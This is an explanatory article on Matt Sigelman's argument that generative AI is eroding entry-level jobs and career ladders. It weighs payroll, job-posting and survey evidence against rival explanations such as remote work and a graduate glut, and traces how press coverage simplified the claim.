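# Matt Sigelman's argument that generative AI is removing the first rung of career ladders

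## What does Sigelman claim, and how would AI remove the first rung?

Matt Sigelman is an American labor-market analyst and the president of the Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people move between jobs. Since at least 2024 he has argued that generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, threatens entry-level jobs, which people can get with little or no experience and use to move up in a field. Beginners in offices have long learned by doing routine work such as first drafts, simple analyses and background research. AI now does much of that work well, so Sigelman argues that employers have less reason to hire beginners. If employers stop hiring them, he argues, fewer people will grow into experts and employers will eventually run short. He also expects AI to make some other jobs easier to enter.

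Sigelman came to the subject through his work with data on jobs. After a degree in public policy and jobs at the consultancy McKinsey and the bank Capital One, he spent two decades as chief executive and then chairman of the company now called Lightcast, which gathers online job postings and extracts the skills and credentials employers ask for. He told the newsletter writer Nafez, in *The Shifting Career Ladder*, that his thinking changed around 2008, when New York State brought the company in to help job centers swamped with laid-off finance workers. He decided that matching one person to one opening at a time relied too much on luck. About five years ago he founded the Burning Glass Institute. It holds the career histories of some 65 million US workers, around 40% of the workforce, so its researchers can follow people after a first job, which they couldn't do with postings alone.

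### The steps of the argument

Sigelman explained his reasoning in a Spring 2026 interview with Molly Galvin, *The Key Lever for Increasing the Productivity of our Workforce Is Learning*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He starts from the learning curve, or how a worker's productivity rises with time in a job. A bus driver's curve is short. He says her job doesn't change that much whether she has driven for three weeks or thirty years. A data scientist's curve is long and slow, and an expert can do far more than a newcomer.

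In jobs with a long learning curve, employers have tended to hire graduates for their capacity to learn, since few of them can do much yet. New hires start with simple tasks, move on to somewhat harder ones, and develop intuition over several years. The employer gets routine work done now and a chance at having an expert later. With generative AI, the employer can get the routine work done without hiring a junior. Sigelman calls it "super tempting" for an employer to skip the beginner and hire someone already good, who can get more out of the AI.

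As a result, Sigelman argues, employers lose the process that used to supply them with experts. Students also have to "start their career in the middle", with skills at 22 that earlier graduates didn't need until 27.

Joseph Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School and Sigelman's frequent co-author, gave Daniel Serfaty an example in the podcast episode *AI's Expertise Upheaval*. A credit analyst decides whether a company should let a buyer pay later. In the first year, the analyst mostly applies the company's rules about account size, location, price and the buyer's history. Generative AI does well at decisions with clear rules and long records behind them, so a first-year analyst becomes poor value. But after three to five years, the same analyst can judge complicated transactions, see when the rules need changing and catch the AI's mistakes. The problem, Fuller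 said, is that there can't be experienced analysts unless they were first employed as beginners.

The argument depends on AI being good at basic tasks and on human experts remaining valuable. Fuller thinks they are, for now. He told Charter, a publication about work, that current AI raises the premium on expertise because experts ask it more precise questions and are more likely to notice when it makes things up. He also wondered whether experts might end up training the software that replaces them. If that happened, a shortage of human experts would matter much less to employers, but it would still matter almost as much to graduates.

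Sigelman made this argument well before the *Issues* interview, and before Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn used much the same image in a 2025 op-ed. In September 2024, he wrote in *Innovation and Lifelong Learning In The Human Economy*, a set of slides for a conference in Estonia, that generative AI would automate entry-level work in many roles, "pulling out the bottom rungs of career ladders". His example was the marketing specialist. He also described the opposite effect: AI would open up jobs with high expertise barriers, such as that of the database architect, who designs how an organization stores and connects its data.

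Sigelman named marketing and database design without explaining how AI would affect each, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A junior marketer learns what persuades customers partly by writing a lot of routine copy and seeing how it does, and AI can take over that practice by writing the copy. Database design is hard to enter because people need a body of technical knowledge before they are any use, and AI can make entry easier by supplying a good part of that knowledge on demand.

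### Growth roles and mastery roles

Sigelman, Fuller and Michael Fenlon, a former head of human resources at the accounting firm PwC, turned the two-sided idea into a classification of occupations. They first published it in *Harvard Business Review* on March 10, 2025, according to the Harvard Project on Workforce's *AI & the Future of Work* listing. *The Expertise Upheaval* (Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues, 2025), a longer version with Erik Leiden and Gwynn Guilford as additional co-authors, followed in July. In their opening lines, which AEI's *workforce development* archive reprints, they expect AI's biggest effects to be less on the number of jobs than on "the level of expertise required to do them".

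They divide the affected occupations into two groups.

| | Growth roles | Mastery roles |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn | Slowly at first, then more and more, as the work demands judgment | Steeply at the start, then little more |
| What AI does | Takes over the beginner's tasks | Supplies technical knowledge that newcomers lack |
| Effect on entry | Harder | Easier |
| US workers | 17.8 million (12%) | 28.6 million (19%) |
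| Examples | Legal associates, marketing specialists, project managers | Network administrators, data warehousing specialists, loan interviewers |

In the published labels, "growth" roles are jobs that a person grows into, and they get harder to enter, while "mastery" roles open up. Both BHEF's *AI's Impact on Early Talent*, from a network of colleges and companies, and AACSB's *Scaffold AI Literacy, Boost Student Employability* (2025), a sponsored article for business schools, confirm this usage. Fuller reversed the labels when he talked to Serfaty, calling the jobs that close "mastery" jobs and the jobs that open "growth" positions. He put the jobs that open at 17% of the total.

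The researchers sorted occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or help with, and by learning curve. For exposure, they relied on a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Wallace Boston, a former university president, writes in *Using AI to Review a Paper*, his close reading of the report, that the selection left 273 occupations. For the learning curve, the researchers used pay. Fuller told Charter that in the jobs where entry narrows, people with several years' experience earn much more than less experienced people in the same role. If employers pay people roughly what they are worth, that gap shows how much workers learn on the job.

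It is a clever proxy, but it depends on that "if". Pay can also rise with experience because an employer rewards seniority, or because weaker performers leave and only the stronger ones remain after ten years. The exposure scores have a weakness too. Boston noted that the people who rated the occupations knew language models well but did not work in those occupations. So the sorting into growth and mastery roles is a forecast that the researchers built from tasks and wages, and it would look the same if no employer had yet changed its hiring.

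Among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, the largest growth roles are general and operations managers, followed by sales representatives and project management specialists. The largest mastery roles are software developers, then accountants and auditors. If the theory is right, AI should be making it easier to start out in software and accounting, which hiring data can check. Juliet Jones-Vlasceanu, who wrote the AACSB article and runs a career-guidance company, reproduces that list and immediately afterwards names accounting among the fields where hiring of beginners suffers most.

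A single job can also belong to both groups. The published report puts legal associates among the growth roles, but Fuller used a contract lawyer as his example when he explained to Charter how AI opens up a job. He said that if software knows contract law and every contract the company has signed, the employer may care less about who got the top grade in the contracts course and more about who is articulate or writes well. A law firm could therefore have fewer openings for juniors but consider a wider range of people for each one.

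"Easier to enter" therefore means that more people could plausibly do the job, not that there will necessarily be more vacancies. Fuller also cautioned Serfaty that employers may keep favoring candidates with the usual credentials, because they compare candidates with one another. Growth roles pay 28% more than mastery roles and are 51% more likely to require a degree, so if the theory is right, AI makes the better-paid growth roles harder to enter and mastery roles easier.

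*How GenAI Could Change The Value of Expertise*, the Burning Glass Institute's summary, describes AI as "poised to affect nearly 50 million U.S. jobs", a figure that circulated with the *Harvard Business Review* article. The two groups in the July report add up to 46.4 million. That total is not an estimate of jobs lost. It counts everyone who now works in the two groups of the 273 occupations, including veterans, and well over half of them are in jobs that should become easier to enter. Even "affect" overstates the change for some of them. The report divides each group further, as Boston describes. Among growth roles, a "flattened pyramid" is an occupation that has many juniors and will need far fewer, and a "severed pathway" is one that has few juniors and loses them. Other growth roles keep their traditional hierarchies or change only gradually. Among mastery roles, construction managers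 face high barriers that AI will do little to lower, and customer service representatives already face low barriers and gain little from AI. The missing first rung concerns some of the 17.8 million workers in growth roles, but the headline figure can't be used to estimate how many.

### Why the shortage would come late

An example with invented numbers shows why an employer might not notice the problem developing. Suppose a firm hires 10 juniors a year, and after five years promotes 3 of them to expert while the other 7 leave. Experts stay ten years, so the firm has 50 juniors and 30 experts, with 3 experts arriving and 3 leaving each year. In year 1, it gives the juniors' routine work to AI and cuts hiring to 4 juniors a year.

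| Year | Juniors hired | Juniors on staff | New experts | Experts on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 44 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 15 | 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 12 |

For five years the cut looks like a pure gain. By year 5 the firm pays 30 fewer junior salaries and has exactly as many experts as before, because the people it is promoting all joined before the cut. The first small cohort comes up for promotion in year 6 and produces 1.2 experts on average, but the firm needs 3. If managers notice at once and go back to hiring 10 juniors in year 7, those juniors become experts in year 12, by which time the firm is down to about 19 experts.

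The example also shows what would prevent the shortage. The firm could promote 3 of every 4 juniors instead of 3 of every 10, if it chose or trained them that much better. Training them faster would help less, because it would bring some promotions forward but 4 recruits a year at the old promotion rate would still produce only 1.2 experts a year. If AI made each expert two and a half times as productive, 12 could do the work of 30. The firm could also hire experts from its competitors, but only until they had all cut junior hiring too.

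Fuller gave Charter an example that doesn't show up in averages like these. He had studied a professional services firm where about one recruit in 200 rose exceptionally fast, and where AI could automate or assist with 40% to 45% of an entry-level analyst's hours. A firm that used to hire 200 might now hire 110. If each recruit independently has a 1-in-200 chance of being a fast riser, the chance of hiring at least one falls from about 63% to 42%. The real loss could be greater, because the fast risers had often been odd choices, and a firm with fewer places to fill may well stop taking such chances. One of them had finished a doctorate in classics and happened to be interviewed by an office head who had majored in the subject.

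### Automated tasks, fewer beginners, lost learning

People who talk about the missing rung often treat three claims as one: AI automates beginners' tasks, employers hire fewer beginners, and people lose the chance to learn. Any one could be true while the others are false.

Automating entry-level tasks may not reduce entry-level hiring. Sigelman has found that the jobs where AI automates the most are also the jobs where it assists workers the most, and he gave Nafez a correlation of 0.87. He told Galvin that when software takes over a task, other tasks fill the employee's time. Employers could likewise give juniors harder work from the start. BHEF quotes a talent executive at a Fortune 500 company who was increasing hiring in some entry-level roles, reducing it in others and redesigning still others.

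Beginner hiring can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. BHEF lists economic uncertainty, smaller training budgets and a general preference for experienced people. Sigelman told Galvin that the shift is "not just a speculative finding", because his data show many knowledge occupations moving away from entry-level hiring and toward experts. That evidence, from studies such as the institute's "No Country for Young Grads", is about hiring. Showing that AI caused the change also requires comparing jobs that AI can do much of with jobs that it can't.

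Juniors can keep their jobs and still lose the chance to learn. Someone who passes every first draft to a chatbot may not get much practice. BHEF reports that 77% of entry-level workers said employers expected more of them because of AI, even as they had fewer opportunities to develop skills. A firm could also hire fewer juniors and teach them better. Evidence about learning will take the longest to arrive. Graduates who started work when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will not have five years' experience until late 2027, so a shortage of experts is still a prediction, even if the hiring numbers prove solid.

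Sigelman doesn't forecast mass unemployment. "So far, there is little evidence of big drops in employment," he told Galvin. He won't rule out serious displacement, but he thinks general-purpose technologies change how people work much more often than whether they work. His main precedent is the internet. By his count, nine in ten Americans work in an occupation that makes substantial use of it, including barbers whose customers book online, and relatively few people lost a job to it. He thinks the fear of automation comes from the industrial era, when employers reduced jobs to one or two tasks, so a machine that could do those tasks could do the whole job.

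Fuller puts less trust in precedent. He told Serfaty that AI, unlike every earlier technology, improves itself, and that it has been getting better faster than he and his colleagues predicted. He describes a break-even line, the level of skill above which hiring a person still makes more economic sense than using the software, and he thinks that line is probably rising. If it is, the skill graduates need to start in the middle of the ladder, as Sigelman wants them to learn to do, will keep rising while colleges redesign their courses.

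## Do the data show that AI is closing entry-level jobs?

US employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs where AI can do much of the work. Payroll records and online career histories both show this, though household surveys show a much smaller decline. It is harder to establish that AI is the reason, because remote work, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a surplus of graduates could each have produced part of the decline.

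### What Sigelman's institute found

The institute made its main case in *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, July 2025), which argues that recent graduates' troubles come from lasting changes in the economy and won't pass with the business cycle. The paper gives four causes. AI now does many junior tasks, which is the expertise upheaval again. Employers have kept their staffs lean and avoided risky hires since the pandemic. AI speeds up these changes. There is also a "graduate glut", Sigelman's phrase for having more degree holders than jobs that need a degree.

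The entry-level share of job postings fell from 43% to 28% in software, from 35% to 22% in data jobs and from 41% to 26% in consulting, according to Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025). Recruiting Headlines' *Unemployment Rate Among Gen Z Grads Up Sharply* gives the period as 2018 to 2024. The blogger da rattler (2025) noted in *Young college grads face rising unemployment, underemployment* that 52% of the class of 2023 were underemployed a year after graduating, meaning that their jobs didn't require their degrees.

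These numbers show a bad market for graduates, but not how much each of the four causes contributed. A glut could produce 52% underemployment without any AI. The postings figures compare 2018 with 2024, so they can't show whether the share fell before or after ChatGPT appeared. AI could also reduce hiring indirectly, before it can do the work. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, said in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon, so they see no reason to invest in a new graduate today.

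In November 2026 the institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the nonprofit RAISE US. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US with more than $500 million for education and training (Fortune, 2026). The report's main figure is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, which the researchers calculated by extending the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present. The trend projects about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

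White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for roughly half of the shortfall, and the rest is jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued.

That second half depends heavily on the trend. Suppose white-collar growth would have slowed by half a percentage point a year after 2019 anyway, perhaps because the workforce was aging. The trend would then lead to about 32.3 million jobs, and the shortfall would shrink to about 0.4 million. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, a study of the whole US economy, makes a similar objection to such calculations. It argues that falling unemployment had boosted job growth before the pandemic and that it was unrealistic to expect the boost to continue. The institute's trend is a little less open to this objection because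 it starts in 2005 and so includes the financial crisis as well as the long recovery.

The report also gives the entry-level share of postings, which bears more directly on the first rung. In industries that use AI widely, that share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This is a much smaller drop than the one in *No Country*, where the share fell by about a third, from 43% to 28%. The two reports cover different periods and group jobs differently, so the figures don't contradict each other. The newer figure is better evidence about AI because it has a comparison group.

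Even so, industries that use a lot of AI differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring may explain some of the missing jobs.

### What job postings and online profiles can show

Job postings show what employers ask for, not how many people they hire. An employer can fill ten positions from one ad, or leave up an ad for a job it doesn't plan to fill. The entry-level share of postings can also fall because senior postings increase while the number of entry-level postings stays the same.

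Researchers also have to decide what counts as entry-level. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site, put the entry-level share of software development postings at 4.5% in early 2026. The institute's figure for 2024 was 28%. Very little of that difference can be a real change over two years, so the two organizations must define the term quite differently. Either share means little without its definition, though a trend within one dataset may still be informative.

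Online career histories come closer to measuring actual hiring, since they record the jobs people took. But people write their own profiles, and a marketing graduate working in a café may be less likely to update theirs than one who has just started in marketing. Researchers also have to infer from each entry how senior the job was. Neither kind of data records why an employer didn't hire.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

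*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. The November 2025 version reports a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The estimate controls for shocks to each firm, so a company that cut all its staff at the same rate would not add to it.

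In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues lead with a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

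The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a trend. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The researchers prefer the new measure because it requires no modeling choices. They had also improved their data processing. Their short summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), says that the estimates allowing for firm-wide hiring changes still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how the researchers specify them.

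Two details fit Sigelman's account well. Young workers in exposed jobs aren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before, so the gap comes from hiring. And the decline appears in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work. The researchers judged how people use AI from records of what users ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do.

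But the same study fits poorly with Sigelman's classification of jobs. In the November 2025 version, the leading examples of exposed occupations with falling youth employment are software developers and customer service representatives. Sigelman and his co-authors count both as mastery roles, which AI should make easier to enter. The institute's own postings figures also show beginners' share of software ads falling. "Easier to enter" could be read to mean only that more kinds of people can do the job, but if fewer young people get in, the lower barrier hasn't helped them much so far. The data support the general claim about beginners better than they support the sorting into growth and mastery roles.

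### Firms that adopt AI

Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare firms that use it with firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared them using online résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 firms met this definition. They make up under 4% of the sample but account for about 16% of the jobs.

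Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change. A stricter comparison, between juniors and seniors at the same firm, gave about the same figure. As in the payroll study, slower hiring accounts for most of the decline.

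Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined the tasks listed in ads for junior jobs. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in these ads after 2023, but tasks previously done by senior workers didn't measurably move into them. So far, the ads show little sign that employers are giving beginners harder work instead, as some people hope they will.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, but few firms could have automated much junior work that quickly. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut back on hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, which is close to Levanon's explanation. They can't test this directly, and they point out that the decline may be temporary if employers expected too much. But models have become far more capable since early 2023, so employers who expected too much then could be correct today.

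A study of more than 21,000 firms by the financial software company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs found nearly the opposite. At the firms that spent the most on AI, entry-level headcount grew 12% in the two years after adoption, as Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, told her that heavy users of AI "are hiring more than anyone else".

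Part of the disagreement may come from who counts as an adopter, since a firm can pay for a lot of AI without recruiting anyone to build it into its work. Growing firms may also buy more AI and hire more people for the same reason. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison within firms handles that problem better, but not completely, because firms choose when to adopt. Their comparison also can't show what happened to junior jobs overall. If the people whom adopters turned away found similar jobs elsewhere, the gap between adopters and other firms would widen without any loss of junior jobs in the economy.

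### Other reasons to hire fewer beginners

The leading rival explanation is remote work. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told Gaines that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. He thinks employers are reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train remotely, and that remote work lets them recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that remote work explained the rise in young graduates' unemployment better than AI did.

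Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Range |
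|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates doesn't change the gap, although the researchers' measure of sensitivity to rates comes mostly from how rates affected goods industries before 2020. Accounting for remote work changes it slightly. Accounting for education cuts the gap in half and leaves it statistically uncertain.

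The education result is hard to interpret. Jobs that need degrees may have suffered for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

They also address Deming's point about timing. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground for two years before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were back to about their 2018–19 position relative to other jobs. If the decline were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but young workers in exposed jobs have lost about another 17 points since. This argument doesn't rule out remote work, which could still explain a continuing decline.

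The graduate glut is a weaker alternative explanation for this finding. Having more graduates compete for the same jobs would raise unemployment and underemployment, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the number of young people in those jobs. The glut does help explain why graduates' job prospects were worsening earlier. Employ America, a research group, notes that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other workers just before the pandemic.

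Some of the weakness may not be specific to graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and suggests that AI probably isn't the cause. *No Country*, which used older data, had described a stable market for people without degrees, according to The College Fix. If employers are hiring less overall, people looking for a first job will suffer more than people who already have jobs.

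### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, the kind of rise one might expect if AI were shutting them out. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to compare June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

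They then added people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work, which slightly supports Deming's explanation.

Differences in who each group includes explain much of the apparent conflict with the payroll study. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample in 2022. An 11% fall in those occupations equals about 6% of the age group's jobs, but growth in other occupations offset most of the loss, and the group's total employment fell only 1.9%. That total would include a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a store.

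Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, found signs of this kind of shift. They measured each college major's exposure by the occupations its graduates had typically entered. According to the Census Bureau's page for the paper, initial employment for the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay in exposed jobs. These findings are compatible if the jobs pay what they used to but fewer graduates get them.

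Fairlie and Wu's choice of years could also hide a slow decline. If hiring began to weaken in 2023, three of their four comparison summers already include some of that weakening, so 2026 would not show a spike. The official unemployment rates are consistent with this. In March 2025, the rate was 5.8% for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.2% for all workers, according to Marketplace's *Overeducated and underemployed* (2025). By Gaines's account, the rates in June 2026 were 5.7% and 4.1%, the same gap of 1.6 percentage points.

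The choice of dataset explains some of the disagreement but does not settle it. The monthly household survey contains few people of a given age in a given occupation, so it can miss a real change. The payroll sample is much larger, but it overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a government survey larger than the monthly one. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. Part of the discrepancy comes from revisions to how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but a difference that large is a good reason not to apply the 19% to the whole country.

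### Evidence on lost learning

All of this evidence is about hiring, and there is far less on whether the beginners who do get jobs now learn less in them. Heck told the US Senate that people rarely discuss this loss of learning, though it may matter more than a fall in the number of stepping-stone jobs.

In the survey that BHEF cites, entry-level workers reported fewer chances to develop skills, but the survey didn't test their abilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. That supports Sigelman's belief that experience is still valuable, but it doesn't show whether today's junior workers are gaining that experience.

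Hosseini and Lichtinger's task data bear a little more directly on Sigelman's argument. If AI takes the routine tasks out of junior jobs and nothing harder replaces them, beginners have less to practice on. But the data come from job ads, which are a poor record of what people do at work. The same study found that promotion rates rose slightly at firms that adopted AI. Juniors there may be learning faster, or the firms may have fewer juniors to choose from and promote them sooner.

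## How did the claim spread, and what did the coverage leave out?

In a 2026 survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, which Gaines cites, 47% of recent graduates said AI had affected hiring in their field. Some will have learned this from their own job searches, but since May 2025 newspapers and magazines have also told them repeatedly that AI is breaking the bottom of the career ladder. Reporters often quoted Sigelman or used his institute's data, and he usually gave them more than one cause for the problem.

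### Who said the bottom rung was breaking

The famous version of the phrase comes from Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer. The New York Times published his op-ed *I'm a LinkedIn Executive. I See the Bottom Rung of the Career Ladder Breaking* on May 19, 2025. He wrote, "Breaking first is the bottom rung of the career ladder," and compared office workers' situation with the decline of manufacturing in the 1980s.

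Sigelman had used the image eight months earlier, in his slides for the Estonian conference. He also had his own variant, in which careers start partway up the ladder. It appears in Futuro Health's podcast episode *Will AI Start Careers In The Middle?*, which was online by March 2025. No evidence shows that either man borrowed from the other. The career ladder is an old metaphor, and its lowest rung is a natural image for entry-level jobs.

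Raman's op-ed spread much more widely than a set of conference slides. In Masters of Scale's *AI will break the career ladder; that's good news*, he told host Bob Safian that an op-ed he wrote the year before had only "percolated here or there", while this one addressed a tension many people already felt. He had written the newer op-ed largely to start a conversation about AI and work.

Raman had also hedged the claim. *AI is 'breaking' entry-level jobs that Gen Z workers need* (Ma, 2025), a Fortune article published six days later, included most of his hedges, but its headline left them out. Raman conceded that nobody had definitive evidence that AI was behind the weak market for graduates. He noted that executives still wanted young people's ideas, and that some juniors were getting advanced work sooner because of AI. He later told Safian that AI was disrupting entry-level tasks, "not jobs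 writ large". The headline did have a basis in the op-ed, though, which opens by warning of a threat to "a substantial number of the entry-level jobs".

A month after the op-ed, Raman's colleague Dan Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, wasn't ready to go as far as calling the rung broken, according to Marioni (2025) in *LinkedIn COO says the bottom rung of Gen Z's job ladder isn't*. As a young consultant at Bain, Shapero spent much of his time making slides and looking up research reports in the library. Software does that now, he said, and Bain still hires scores of graduates to do other parts of the work. Some of the firm's partners had started out cutting squares of colored paper with a scalpel, because PowerPoint didn't exist. His account is a good objection to the assumption that automating tasks eliminates jobs, but it relies on his recollections of a single firm.

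### The Wall Street Journal story

On July 28, 2025, The Wall Street Journal published the institute's data in *AI Is Wrecking an Already Fragile Job Market for College Graduates*, by Lindsay Ellis and Katherine Bindley. They began with employers who were using AI in place of beginners. The chief executive of an Ohio consulting firm, for instance, had skipped hiring a summer intern and run his social-media copy through ChatGPT. They then cited the institute's finding that a smaller share of each graduating class since 2020 had found jobs requiring a degree.

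Sigelman makes two remarks in the article and doesn't mention AI in either. First, he observed that the industries where graduate hiring had slowed most, such as information and finance, were still growing. He took this as a sign that employers were becoming more efficient and that they saw no immediate downside to hiring fewer inexperienced people. Second, he described a "tectonic shift" in hiring, with employers more likely to let entry-level workers go and often hiring more experienced ones.

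Both remarks match the lean-staffing explanation in *No Country for Young Grads*. Sigelman may well have thought that AI was part of the new efficiency. Readers would have assumed so, because the next passage is about chief executives who expect AI to bring deep job cuts. But none of his quoted remarks blame AI, even in part.

Ellis and Bindley's article was more careful than its headline. They wrote that a long white-collar hiring slump and fears of recession had weakened the old bargain between employers and graduates, and that AI now threatened to break it. They also reported that the investment firm Carlyle, where 90% of staff use generative AI tools, was hiring as many beginners as before. The headline's "already fragile" hints at the earlier weakening, but "is wrecking" presents the threat from AI as damage it is already doing.

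Some of the numbers in the article also started falling too early for AI to explain the whole decline. The classes of 2021 and 2022 graduated before ChatGPT came out. The venture-capital firm SignalFire, which the reporters cite, found that the entry-level share of hires at the 15 largest tech companies had halved since 2019. It also found that recent graduates fell from 11% of new hires in 2022 to 7% in 2024. If both figures describe the same group, the share in 2019 was about 14%, so about three percentage points of the seven-point drop came by 2022.

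Sigelman's remark about letting people go has held up less well than the rest. *No Country* reported, as The College Fix noted, that layoff rates for young graduates had nearly doubled from their pre-pandemic level. But by November 2026, his institute and RAISE US were writing that the missing white-collar workers "aren't being laid off". The second statement covers white-collar workers of all ages, so both can be true. Still, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Sigelman's own theory point to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

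Ellis sounded milder on the radio than in the article, where a graduate's mentor warns him that the work of making apps and websites pleasant to use may not exist in five years. On WNYC's *A Tough Job Market For Young Grads*, she suggested that someone in that job might instead work more with AI and less directly with code.

Within five days, Fortune (2025) published a rebuttal that blamed the economy and quoted the economist Brad DeLong urging caution about holding AI responsible. From Ma's article to this one, the magazine had published three different messages in about ten weeks: "breaking", "isn't breaking" and "don't blame AI".

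### How several causes became one

Other outlets simplified the institute's findings much more than the Journal did. Gill (2025), in the Seattle Red article *College grads face job crisis as artificial intelligence disrupts entry-level market*, named only AI in the headline, although the institute's report gave several causes. Gill also wrote that graduates' unemployment rate had "plummeted" until it was virtually equal to that of workers with only a high school diploma, when the rate had actually risen. The institute found that the gap between graduates and less educated young people was the narrowest in 30 years, not that it had almost closed.

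Even the correct version of that comparison is weak evidence about AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whose work Fortune described, found that young people without degrees had become much less likely to look for work. Their labor force participation has fallen seven percentage points since 1997. People who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed, so this group's unemployment rate can fall without any more of them having jobs. The gap with graduates then narrows even if the graduates' unemployment rate hasn't changed.

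BambooHR, which makes human-resources software, said on its news site that the first step in the career ladder "has vanished". In the same article, Gad Levanon gives two causes, expected automation and the glut of graduates. Neither explains why the step would have vanished entirely, and the institute's own figures don't show that it has. More than a quarter of software postings were still entry-level in 2024.

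Some journalists used the same research to report a cause other than AI. The College Fix led with the graduate glut, which the institute's chief of staff, Shrinidhi Rao, had stressed in an email. Nine days after the Journal story, Marketplace explained that many jobs now require degrees simply because more people have them. Sigelman told the program that managers had come to see a degree as "a minimum ticket to ride", a complaint about employers' habits that would make sense even without AI.

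The underemployment figures had also made news before AI became the usual explanation. In February 2024 the Journal ran the headline "Half of College Grads Are Working Jobs That Don't Use Their Degrees", which the Burning Glass Institute's *What's New at BGI* lists among its press coverage. Half is close to the 52% that *No Country* gave for the class of 2023, so the situation looked much the same in both years, although editors had a more dramatic explanation for it by the summer of 2025.

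Sigelman pushed back most clearly in a Washington Post story of May 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026). "We have a graduate glut," he said, but he called the belief that computer science graduates are professionally doomed "very much exaggerated". In the institute's preliminary analysis, their prospects had clearly worsened, but they were still doing better than graduates in most other majors.

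The Post's reporter agreed that the root causes came before AI, and named slow job growth in industries that employ graduates, higher borrowing costs and unpredictable federal policy. The line under the Inquirer's headline mentions only AI. The Journal's display type also gave just one cause, though its article gave several.

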